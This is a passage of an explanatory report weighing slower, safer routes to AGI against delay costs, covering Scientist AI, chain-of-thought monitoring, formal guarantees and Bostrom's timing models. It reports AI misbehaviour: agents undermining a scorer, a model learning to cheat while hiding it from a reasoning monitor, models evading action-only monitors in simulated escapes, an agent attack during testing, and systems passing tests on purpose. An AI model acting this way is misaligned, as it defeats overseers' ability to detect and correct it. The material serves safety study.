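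Developers can also measure how well their safeguards work as systems improve. METR gave agents a hidden second task alongside their assigned one and had another model look for signs of it. The monitor's success depended on the two models' relative capabilities. Before building a stronger agent, developers can use experiments like this to help estimate how far an agent's capabilities can exceed its monitor's before monitoring fails. The estimate could still be wrong if the new agent misbehaves in a way that earlier ones did not, or if its reasoning is no longer readable.

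Developers can use theory to assess danger before they have a working system. In 2022 Cotra argued that AI trained to earn high scores might, once capable enough, try to seize control of the scoring. Four years later the agents in OpenAI's test put great effort into undermining a scorer, which is some evidence for her argument. But some agents also risked their own results to help the group, which a simple theory of agents pursuing their own scores would not have predicted. The theory also gives no date or probability for a catastrophe, so it is more useful for deciding what to look for than for estimating how much risk developers are running.

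A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one puts the burden of proof on the developer, as supporters of refusal want, and lets outsiders look for weaknesses in the argument before the developer goes ahead. Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early one, in which the company argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible."

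METR (2026) criticized a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Waiting for that evidence did no great harm because the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, but if a model could cause one, its developer would need the evidence before releasing it.

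Anthropic's August report shows how much wording can matter. The company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. Outside forecasters had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A safety case based on his forecast would have greatly underestimated the pace.

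In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks later, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would have ended before the review appeared. For outside reviewers to judge a model before it helps build the next one, they will have to work much faster or the wait will have to be longer.

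## Is there a slower route to the same goal?

Refusing the fast route is easier to defend if developers can reach AGI another way, because they then delay AGI instead of giving it up. Researchers have proposed four main alternatives: AI that makes predictions but has no goals, models that reason in text people can read, designs with mathematical guarantees, and narrow tools. These would change what developers build, unlike a limit on the pace of research.

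Not all of the slower routes lead to AGI. Narrow tools don't, so people who favor them have to argue that the world can do without whatever only AGI could provide. Whether a system that answers questions but never acts could be AGI depends on the definition. Aguirre treats high autonomy as part of AGI, which rules such a system out. It might qualify if AGI only has to match capable humans across most intellectual work, since much of that work consists of answering questions.

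### AI that predicts without acting

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, blames the recent misbehavior of AI agents on how developers train them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he explains that models first learn to imitate text that people wrote while pursuing goals. Developers then reward them for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so this training can make models tend to seek both, even if no one asks them to. He expects the misbehavior to get worse as models become more capable, unless developers change the training.

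Bengio's alternative, called Scientist AI, estimates how likely claims are to be true. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that to escape human control, an AI needs intelligence, goals, and the ability to act in the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to calculate how probable an answer is. Bengio and his coauthors compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on a page of code even though playing well takes a large neural network. They expect that learning how the world works will likewise take much less data than learning directly to answer every question about it.

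Each theory gets a weight that depends on how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so a theory 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight and has to fit the data about a thousand times better to reach the same weight. The inference machine then averages over the theories. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a 90% chance that a new drug is harmful while the other gives 2%, the machine reports 46%. Ordinary training might produce a model that uses only the second theory and predicts that the drug is safe.

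*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two rules for training. The first is that the data must separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true." The system can then learn from a politician's false speech without learning to make similar speeches. The speech counts as evidence that the politician said those words, and the system has to estimate separately whether they are true.

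The second rule forbids developers from rewarding the system for what happens after it gives an answer. If they rewarded election forecasts for coming true, for example, the system could learn to make forecasts that change votes. Developers may include later events in a future model's training data, but nobody may use those events to choose between versions of the current model.

Some forecasts affect events even if the AI making them isn't rewarded for doing so. A prediction that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank. The 2025 plan dealt with this partly by asking about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence, but people want to know about the world in which they will read the answer. The 2026 design instead estimates what would happen if the system released a given answer. Sometimes "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" would each come true if released, and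 separate code then chooses between them using rules that people can inspect.

That code also controls whether the system releases an answer. Suppose the chance of some harm is 0.1% if the system stays silent and 1% if it answers. Answering would raise the odds of harm about tenfold, so if the developer has set the limit at fivefold, the code withholds the answer.

### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. By April 2026, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists. In July, the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero said would help it train and test the core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and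 dedicated computing in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

The design is still much more developed in theory than in practice. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm for it. In 2025, Bengio and his coauthors acknowledged that researchers had tried their proposed inference methods only on specialized theories short enough for fairly small networks. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic magazine article from Be Giant.

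The first product will probably be a guardrail, which estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that one of its vice-presidents said only that it would "maybe" end up with a complete model of its own. A guardrail could make the fast route safer, but it is not an alternative to it. It might also encourage developers to deploy agents they would otherwise have held back.

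The 2025 plan also requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agents it watches, and METR's experiments found that a monitor's success depended on how capable it was compared with the agent. Bengio thinks a full version at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars. LawZero could adapt an existing model much more cheaply, but that model would already have learned to imitate people and pursue rewards, which Bengio wants to avoid. The version LawZero can afford therefore offers weaker assurance than the one its proofs describe.

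According to Wiblin, critics argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. If METR's trend holds, a guardrail deployed a year late will have to work on agents that can complete tasks about ten times as long as agents could a year earlier. Bengio replies that with stakes this high, it would be irrational not to try.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent by writing a simple program that asks it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, reports the result back and asks again. Bengio and colleagues pointed this out themselves in 2025, and added that a user might do it by accident. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a single question may be enough, since an accurate answer about how to cure cancer could include building an agent to do it. *Tools want to become agents*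 makes a similar point about any AI that writes plans. The AI may be the most capable resource its user has, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Users also have commercial reasons to add the loop. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that companies build agents because their customers want them. Bengio accepts this and now plans to build an agent. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and to meet a safety goal. Suppose one action has an 80% chance of success and a 5% chance of serious harm, while another has a 60% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of serious harm. If the chance of serious harm had to stay below 1%, the agent would choose the second.

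This would be better than an agent that picked up its goals in training, because people could read both the goal and the limit. But Bengio's claim that the agent can have the same kind of safety guarantees as the predictor goes beyond what he has published. The 2026 paper excludes agents built on top of the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as a subject of current research.

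An agent also searches through many possible plans, which makes the predictor's accidental mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the predictor mistakes one dangerous plan in 10,000 for a safe one. If the agent considers a million dangerous plans, about 100 of them will pass the check, and if any of those looks more effective than the safe plans, the agent will choose it. The 2026 paper does not cover isolated mistakes like these, because it is about predictors that mislead people in a coordinated way.

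Scientist AI still has value despite this objection, because it lets developers decide whether to build an agent around a system without goals, a choice they lose if the model already pursues goals. But the design can't stop other people from building such an agent. Bengio now thinks that a small group using AI to seize power may be a more likely catastrophe than AI escaping control by accident, and an honest predictor could help such a group. He therefore wants international agreements as well as safer designs.

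### Reasoning that people can read

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is useful for safety that many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language. A Transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next fragment of text. To solve a problem that takes more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can read them too. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack read agents' transcripts to work out what the agents had been trying to do.

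Developers may have to give up some efficiency to keep a model's reasoning readable. A text fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it has thousands of numbers. A model that passed those numbers directly from one step to the next could keep much more of its work. Korbak and colleagues call readable reasoning fragile partly because developers might adopt such designs. They ask companies to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release it.

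Companies can also make a model's written reasoning an unreliable guide to its behavior by penalizing the model for what the reasoning reveals. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A weaker model monitoring it caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions. The researchers then penalized the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. After a lot of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed it in its reasoning.

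Suppose a model earns one point for passing a test and loses one when the monitor flags its reasoning. If honest work passes 40% of the time, it earns 0.4 points on average. Cheating openly earns nothing, while cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning earns a full point. Training strengthens whichever behavior earns the most, in this case hidden cheating, so Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the reasoning out of the reward, even though the model may then behave somewhat worse. They call this drawback a "monitorability tax."

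Recent evidence suggests that this restraint will not be enough. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also found that other monitoring methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

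The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, developers can't preserve readable reasoning just by leaving the text alone, because the usual way of making models more capable also reduces their need to write. Developers might have to use weaker models that write more, and the capability they gave up for safety would grow as their competitors' models improved.

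### Designs with mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want developers to prove that a system is safe before anyone uses it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, set out a general plan with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will produce only those outcomes.

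For example, an AI might control the chlorine in a city's drinking water. The world model would describe how each dose affects the water, and the safety statement would set upper and lower limits. The verifier would confirm that the controller stays within those limits in every situation the model allows. But if the model leaves out a leaking pipe, the water can be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

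This problem is much worse for AGI, because the world model would have to cover everything the system might affect, including people. Someone would also have to define harm precisely enough for a proof, which is similar to the difficulty Goertzel raised about the word "friendly." AI that writes proofs can make the verifier's job easier, but it can't guarantee that the world model is accurate or that the definition of harm matches what people want.

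Bengio and colleagues proved a different kind of result in 2026. It says nothing about whether a particular action is safe, and instead limits the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Setting a network's internal values at random many times would produce many predictors, which could be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes them at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is no more than one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the formula's upper limit would be 100%, which offers no reassurance.

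Bengio and his coauthors expect *R* to be tiny because they consider only harms that require a predictor to be wrong in a coordinated way. Suppose a harmful plan has to pass ten separate checks, and a random predictor has a 1% chance of missing the danger at each. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing it every time is one in 100 billion billion. But if the errors share a cause, such as a hidden goal inside the network, the chance could be as high as 1%. The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers and so doesn't directly favor such a goal.

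Nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system, and the paper presents its case for small values as an argument that still needs testing. It also concedes that a network might contain beliefs that it can't express in language, so its explanations could leave them out. One of LawZero's own experiments found that existing language models can detect when researchers interfere with their internal values, including with a method that developers have used in training. A system that could recognize training might behave differently in use.

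Even so, the 2026 result suggests a third option to add to Yudkowsky's old contrast between training opaque systems and designing ones that people understand. People wouldn't understand the network in detail, but they would know enough about how they trained it to limit what it is likely to become. Whether that option exists depends mainly on *C*, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions.

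### Narrow tools

A narrow tool does one kind of work, such as reading medical scans or predicting the shapes of proteins. Many already outperform people at that work, and some are agents that can act within their field, as a self-driving car does. Bengio and his coauthors think narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limited abilities keep the risk of losing control small enough, although several agents could still cooperate in harmful ways.

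Aguirre argues that tools could provide nearly everything people want from AGI, including medical advances, faster science and better education. His Tool AI is broader than a single-purpose program, and people can combine several tools into a larger system that they still oversee.

Nobody has measured how many of AGI's benefits the slower route would deliver, but it clearly varies by benefit. In medicine the loss might be moderate. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for discovery and seven for testing and manufacturing. A tool that halved discovery time would save a year and a half, while AGI that made discovery instant would save three years. AGI would have a larger advantage if it could also shorten the trials, or find treatments by combining ideas from fields that no single tool covers.

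People who want AI to replace human labor would find tools a poor substitute for autonomous systems. Barnett and colleagues hope to automate the whole economy, which requires systems that can work without someone approving each step. A company that had to keep people in charge would also move more slowly than one that did not.

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outperform tools even at purely intellectual work. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think, and it learns from the results, so it should become more intelligent as well as more useful. Defenders of tools can answer that models get most of their knowledge from predicting existing text, which involves no action. That answer was more convincing before companies began to rely heavily on trial and error to teach models to reason and use software. If agents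 have a lasting advantage, a choice to build only tools would have to be enforced, as it would be under Aguirre's proposed ban.

### What the safer choice costs

The alignment tax is the time, money or capability that a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. Researchers have measured it for some safety techniques that companies add to ordinary models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) found that teaching OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions took less than 2% of the computing power used for its original training. The new model did worse on some standard tests, but people strongly preferred its answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that block dangerous requests to Anthropic's models. The filters increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and made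 it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

A company can adopt these measures and stay competitive, and the first one improved the product. But they make the fast route safer, so they are little guide to what a company would lose by leaving it. LawZero says that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true, the design could put a company at a disadvantage, because an accurate system can still be slow, expensive to run or unable to act. Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI need not cost more than current methods and might be more capable. He thinks the leading companies have ignored it because fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already do. A company would have to divert staff and computing power to find out whether he is right, and would fall behind if he were wrong.

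| Alternative | Safety cost | State in late 2026 | Would it reach AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Unmeasured; a full-scale version would need billions of dollars | Theory and early components | Perhaps, if AGI need not act on its own |
| Readable reasoning | Some efficiency, probably more as models improve | In wide use, but becoming less reliable | Yes, as a safer version of the fast route |
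| Mathematical guarantees | Probably high, since someone must model each setting | Proofs for limited systems; untested assumptions for general ones | Unknown |
| Narrow tools | Low within one field, high for general work | In wide use | No |

The alternatives that developers can use today are either safer versions of the fast route or substitutes for AGI. Scientist AI is the best candidate for a real slower route, but nobody has shown that it works at scale. So a developer who refuses the fast route now can't count on reaching AGI by another one.

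The earlier example assumed that the slower route was certain to work. Suppose instead that it has only a 50% chance of producing AGI, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. Choosing it would mean a 2.5% chance of catastrophe, a 47.5% chance of AGI without catastrophe, and a 50% chance of no AGI. The fast route would still carry a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of AGI without one. Someone who thinks AGI is urgently needed might now prefer the fast route. But if the slower route failed, the developer could still return to the fast one, perhaps with better safeguards.

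## How much safety must a year of delay buy?

If a developer takes the slower route, people whom AGI might have saved will die during the delay. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 0.73%. If AGI would prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than are lost only if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.73 percentage points.

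In the earlier example, the slower route takes eight years longer and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. During the wait, 5.9% of people die, but the risk falls by 15 percentage points, so the slower route is much better. If it lowered the risk only to 15%, the reduction would be 5 points, and the slower route would seem slightly worse. But this comparison slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because people who die during the wait can't also die in the catastrophe. After correcting for that, the two routes are tied, with about 80% of people surviving on average.

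### The assumptions

The calculation is only as good as its assumptions, and several of them favor the fast route:

- AGI ends all deaths, for everyone, as soon as it arrives. If it prevented only half of them, a year's delay would cost 0.37 points, and the slower route would win even with a 15% risk.
- A catastrophe kills everyone. A permanent loss of human control might leave many people alive, though perhaps in terrible conditions.
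- Every death counts the same, whatever the person's age.
- Only people now alive count, and only their survival matters. The sum ignores future generations, consent, and anything else AGI might do for people, such as ending poverty.
- The death rate stays the same during the wait. Better medicine would make waiting cheaper, and a war or pandemic would make it more expensive.
- No other danger threatens everyone. If something that AGI could prevent had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, each year of delay would cost another 0.1 points.
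- Both routes are certain to work, their risks are known, and no rival takes the fast route in the meantime.

The 0.73-point threshold is harder to meet when the risk is smaller. If the risk is 20%, a year of waiting has to remove about a twenty-seventh of it. At Amodei's 25%, it has to remove a smaller share. At the 3% that AI specialists gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, it has to remove about a quarter. At the superforecasters' 0.4%, a year's delay could not meet the threshold even if it removed the risk completely. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so the comparison is rough, but it explains why people who agree about the value of life can disagree completely about waiting.

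### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom gave a much more cautious answer in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" because he counted everyone who might live in the future. That could be more than 10²³ people if humanity survives and settles space. Faster progress might save billions of lives, but extinction would prevent all those future lives.

If civilization could last a billion years, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would add 10 million years to its expected future, and an eight-year delay would be trivial by comparison. The slower route in the example would be better even if it lowered the risk only from 20% to 19.9%.

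Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, disputes this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*. He thinks the argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave nobody to settle space, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build a civilization of its own. He still regards the death of 8 billion people as an absolute disaster, but he would weigh it against the billions of lives that AGI could save or improve, rather than against 10²³ future ones.

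Barnett's objection works only if the AI's civilization would be worth having. He expects sophisticated AI systems to matter morally, and says supporters of delay would have to show that delay permanently improves the far future instead of just postponing AI's takeover. But a person can think AI minds would matter and still doubt that AI systems that killed and replaced humanity would create much of value.

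Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgments are consistent with the break-even calculation. However, he overstates how many people would die during the longer delay when he says that disease and aging would kill nearly a billion. At the present rate, about 600 million people would die from all causes in those ten years.

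### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, the only choice is to launch it now or never. The average person has 40 years left without it. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

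If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

A second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. It uses three rates: the yearly death rate before AGI, *m₀*, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%; the death rate afterward, *m₁*, which is 1/1,400; and the rate at which the risk falls, *r*. To maximize life expectancy, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

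(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in about eight months. The model gives these waiting times for other cases:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
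| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. If the research is very fast, it is soon done, and if it is very slow, too many people die before it achieves much.

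Bostrom then adds complications to the eight-month case. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, they should wait 2.6 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good, they should launch at once. If, in addition, people care less about an extra year the more years they already expect, the best wait is 1.1 years.

The death rate matters more than any of these adjustments. In the running example, Bostrom's second model gives a life expectancy of about 1,067 years on the fast route and 1,045 on the slower one, which slightly favors the fast route. The break-even calculation favored the slower route because it used a death rate of 0.73%, less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%.

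Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. He converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, but most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. At his rate, 18% of people would die during an eight-year delay, compared with about 6% at the present rate of 0.73% a year. Using the present rate in his formula lengthens the best wait in the eight-month case to more than 11 years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

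An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. For someone with a 5% chance of dying this year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AGI by about 5 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old would benefit from the delay if it lowered that risk by a tenth of a point. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best delay shorter.

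### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out consent and what people want. He suspects that an average person offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would think the offer was crazy. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also calls the narrow scope of Bostrom's paper a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then say they are not his recommendations.

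Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only people now alive, but that this view may be part of a better one. He also said the model does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise.

His answer is fair but incomplete, because even people who care mainly about themselves and their families usually want humanity to continue. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the eight-month case, they would wait 11 years, which would cut their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. So the advice to hurry depends on giving future generations almost no weight.

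The same commenter pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people in a lottery differently from allowing technology to advance, even if life expectancy is the same in both cases. That is a good reason to distinguish them, but by giving it he also concedes that life expectancy can't settle whether a risk is acceptable.

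The benefits might not reach everyone, either. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Bostrom accepts that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving the dead for later revival would justify a longer wait, though he notes that very few people have signed up for preservation.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

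The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in a 2024 paper, "The A.I. Dilemma." As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 33% over 40 years. Jones found that the best stopping time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer.

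A simplified example with a single gamble shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and each doubling of income adds half a unit. After ten doublings a year is worth 11 units, so people would accept up to a 45% risk of extinction to become that rich. But if each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, a year can never be worth more than 7 units, and people should refuse any risk above about 14%, however rich AI would make them.

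If AI also doubled people's remaining life expectancy, the 14% limit would rise to 57%. Jones likewise found that his planner would accept much more total risk if AI reduced deaths as well as raising incomes. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical benefits, and it is weaker for anyone who expects AGI to make people richer without making them live much longer.

### Does waiting make AGI safer?

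These models show how much a delay must improve safety to be worthwhile, but they can't predict the actual improvement. If the slower route were just the fast one with eight more years of safety research, that research would have to remove about 16% of the remaining risk every year to lower the risk from 20% to 5%. Bostrom's rates of safety progress are assumptions too.

Barnett doubts that delay would make AI much safer. He argues that aircraft, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that stopping development would interrupt this process. But people can investigate an aircraft crash afterwards, so these examples are weak evidence about accidents that nobody survives. They support releasing weak systems more than they support rushing to build strong ones.

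In 2023, after an open letter called for a pause, opponents argued that safety research needs capable models to study. Researchers improve a system by watching how it behaves, choosing a correction and checking whether it worked. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4. The opponents pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI and relied mostly on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. MIRI led much of that theoretical work and later judged that its efforts had failed.

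*Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a 2022 forum post by someone who had given up research on AI strategy because so much depended on what AGI would turn out to be like, had already made a similar case. Its example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that made up confident-sounding answers when it lacked the correct ones. Researchers could study this as a simple form of deception long before anyone built a model that could deceive people on purpose.

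A commenter on the post framed the disagreement as a choice for safety researchers between ten years, with access to the right kind of AI only in the last two, and six years with access throughout. If a year with access is worth *k* years without it, the first option is worth 8 + 2*k* and the second 6*k*, so the shorter period is better if *k* is more than 2. Another commenter doubted that capable models teach researchers so much. They compared AI experiments to running a new engine and learning only that it works better or worse than expected. To understand the engine, people have to open it up and put sensors inside, and most work on making AI more capable doesn't do that.

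Opponents of delay argue that safety researchers need capable models to study. That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Amodei saw little point in a pause when models could not yet act coherently as agents, but he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He accepts the opponents' premise and concludes that researchers now have models worth slowing down to study. Because his plan lets training continue, researchers would also keep getting new ones.

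The extra year or two that he hopes for would have to lower the risk by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points to break even. If it removed even a fifth of a 25% risk, that would be a 5-point reduction, more than three times what a two-year delay requires. At Bostrom's higher death rate, the same reduction would only about justify a two-year delay.

The evidence that researchers would achieve this much is indirect. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned things they had not learned from weaker models, but models have also become harder to monitor, so safety research may have to advance just to keep safety from declining. More time helps only if companies use it for safety.

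### Stockpiled computing power

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If developers stop training larger models while chipmakers keep improving and selling chips, computing power builds up. When the pause ends, developers can use it all at once and jump to a much more capable model, skipping the intermediate ones that would have revealed new faults. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang. Bostrom adds that people would have no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems. In the worst case, a pause would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, and then nobody could control who built it.

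The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow by about a third during a one-year pause and sixteenfold during a ten-year one, and companies could add to the jump by buying more chips. The jump is a serious objection to a long pause that stops only training, but a much weaker objection to Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

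Governments could reduce the problem by limiting chips, or by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs instead of lifting a ban in one step. Limiting chips would be difficult because people also use them for games, science and ordinary business. The stockpile may already exist. A commenter on the 2022 post thought that current hardware could run superhuman AI cheaply once someone found the right methods. If so, waiting adds less to the danger, because the missing methods are holding AI back.

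Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A pause meant to be temporary could also become permanent. In the running example, a 10% chance of that would remove nearly all of the slower route's advantage, because the calculation counts a death from old age without AGI as equal to a death in a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks dying at 90 is much less bad than dying at 9 will worry less about a permanent pause and about delay in general.

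### Waiting until AGI exists

If AI comes to do most research, it could speed up safety work along with other research, which could make a short pause late in development more valuable than a long one now. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers first have a system ready to become AGI, because researchers could test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. In one version of his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

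A risk that starts at 20% would fall to about 10.5% in the first 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch under the model. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If AGI were five years away, the best choice in this version of the model would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

In the running example, a developer could take the fast route for two years and then pause for 1.3 years. At a death rate of 0.73%, the pause would save 9.5 points and lose about 1, for a net gain of 8.5. The slower route saves 15 points and loses 5.9, for a net gain of 9.1, so the two are almost equally good. At Bostrom's death rate, the late pause is clearly better.

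All of this depends on how much AI can speed up safety research. AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, but safety research often lacks such checks, and some faults appear only after months of use.

Bostrom also models a developer who tests the system during the pause and launches when the results look good enough. He assumes that a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. In the version where AGI is available immediately, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Real tests might help even less, because a dangerous system that recognized them could pass on purpose.

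The most doubtful assumption in Bostrom's models is that AGI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. Under that assumption, a developer can hold a finished system for a year or more and lose only time. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A developer that plans to pause after building AGI has to be able to contain it during the pause, before doing the safety research that the pause is meant to allow.

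## Does one developer's refusal change the outcome?

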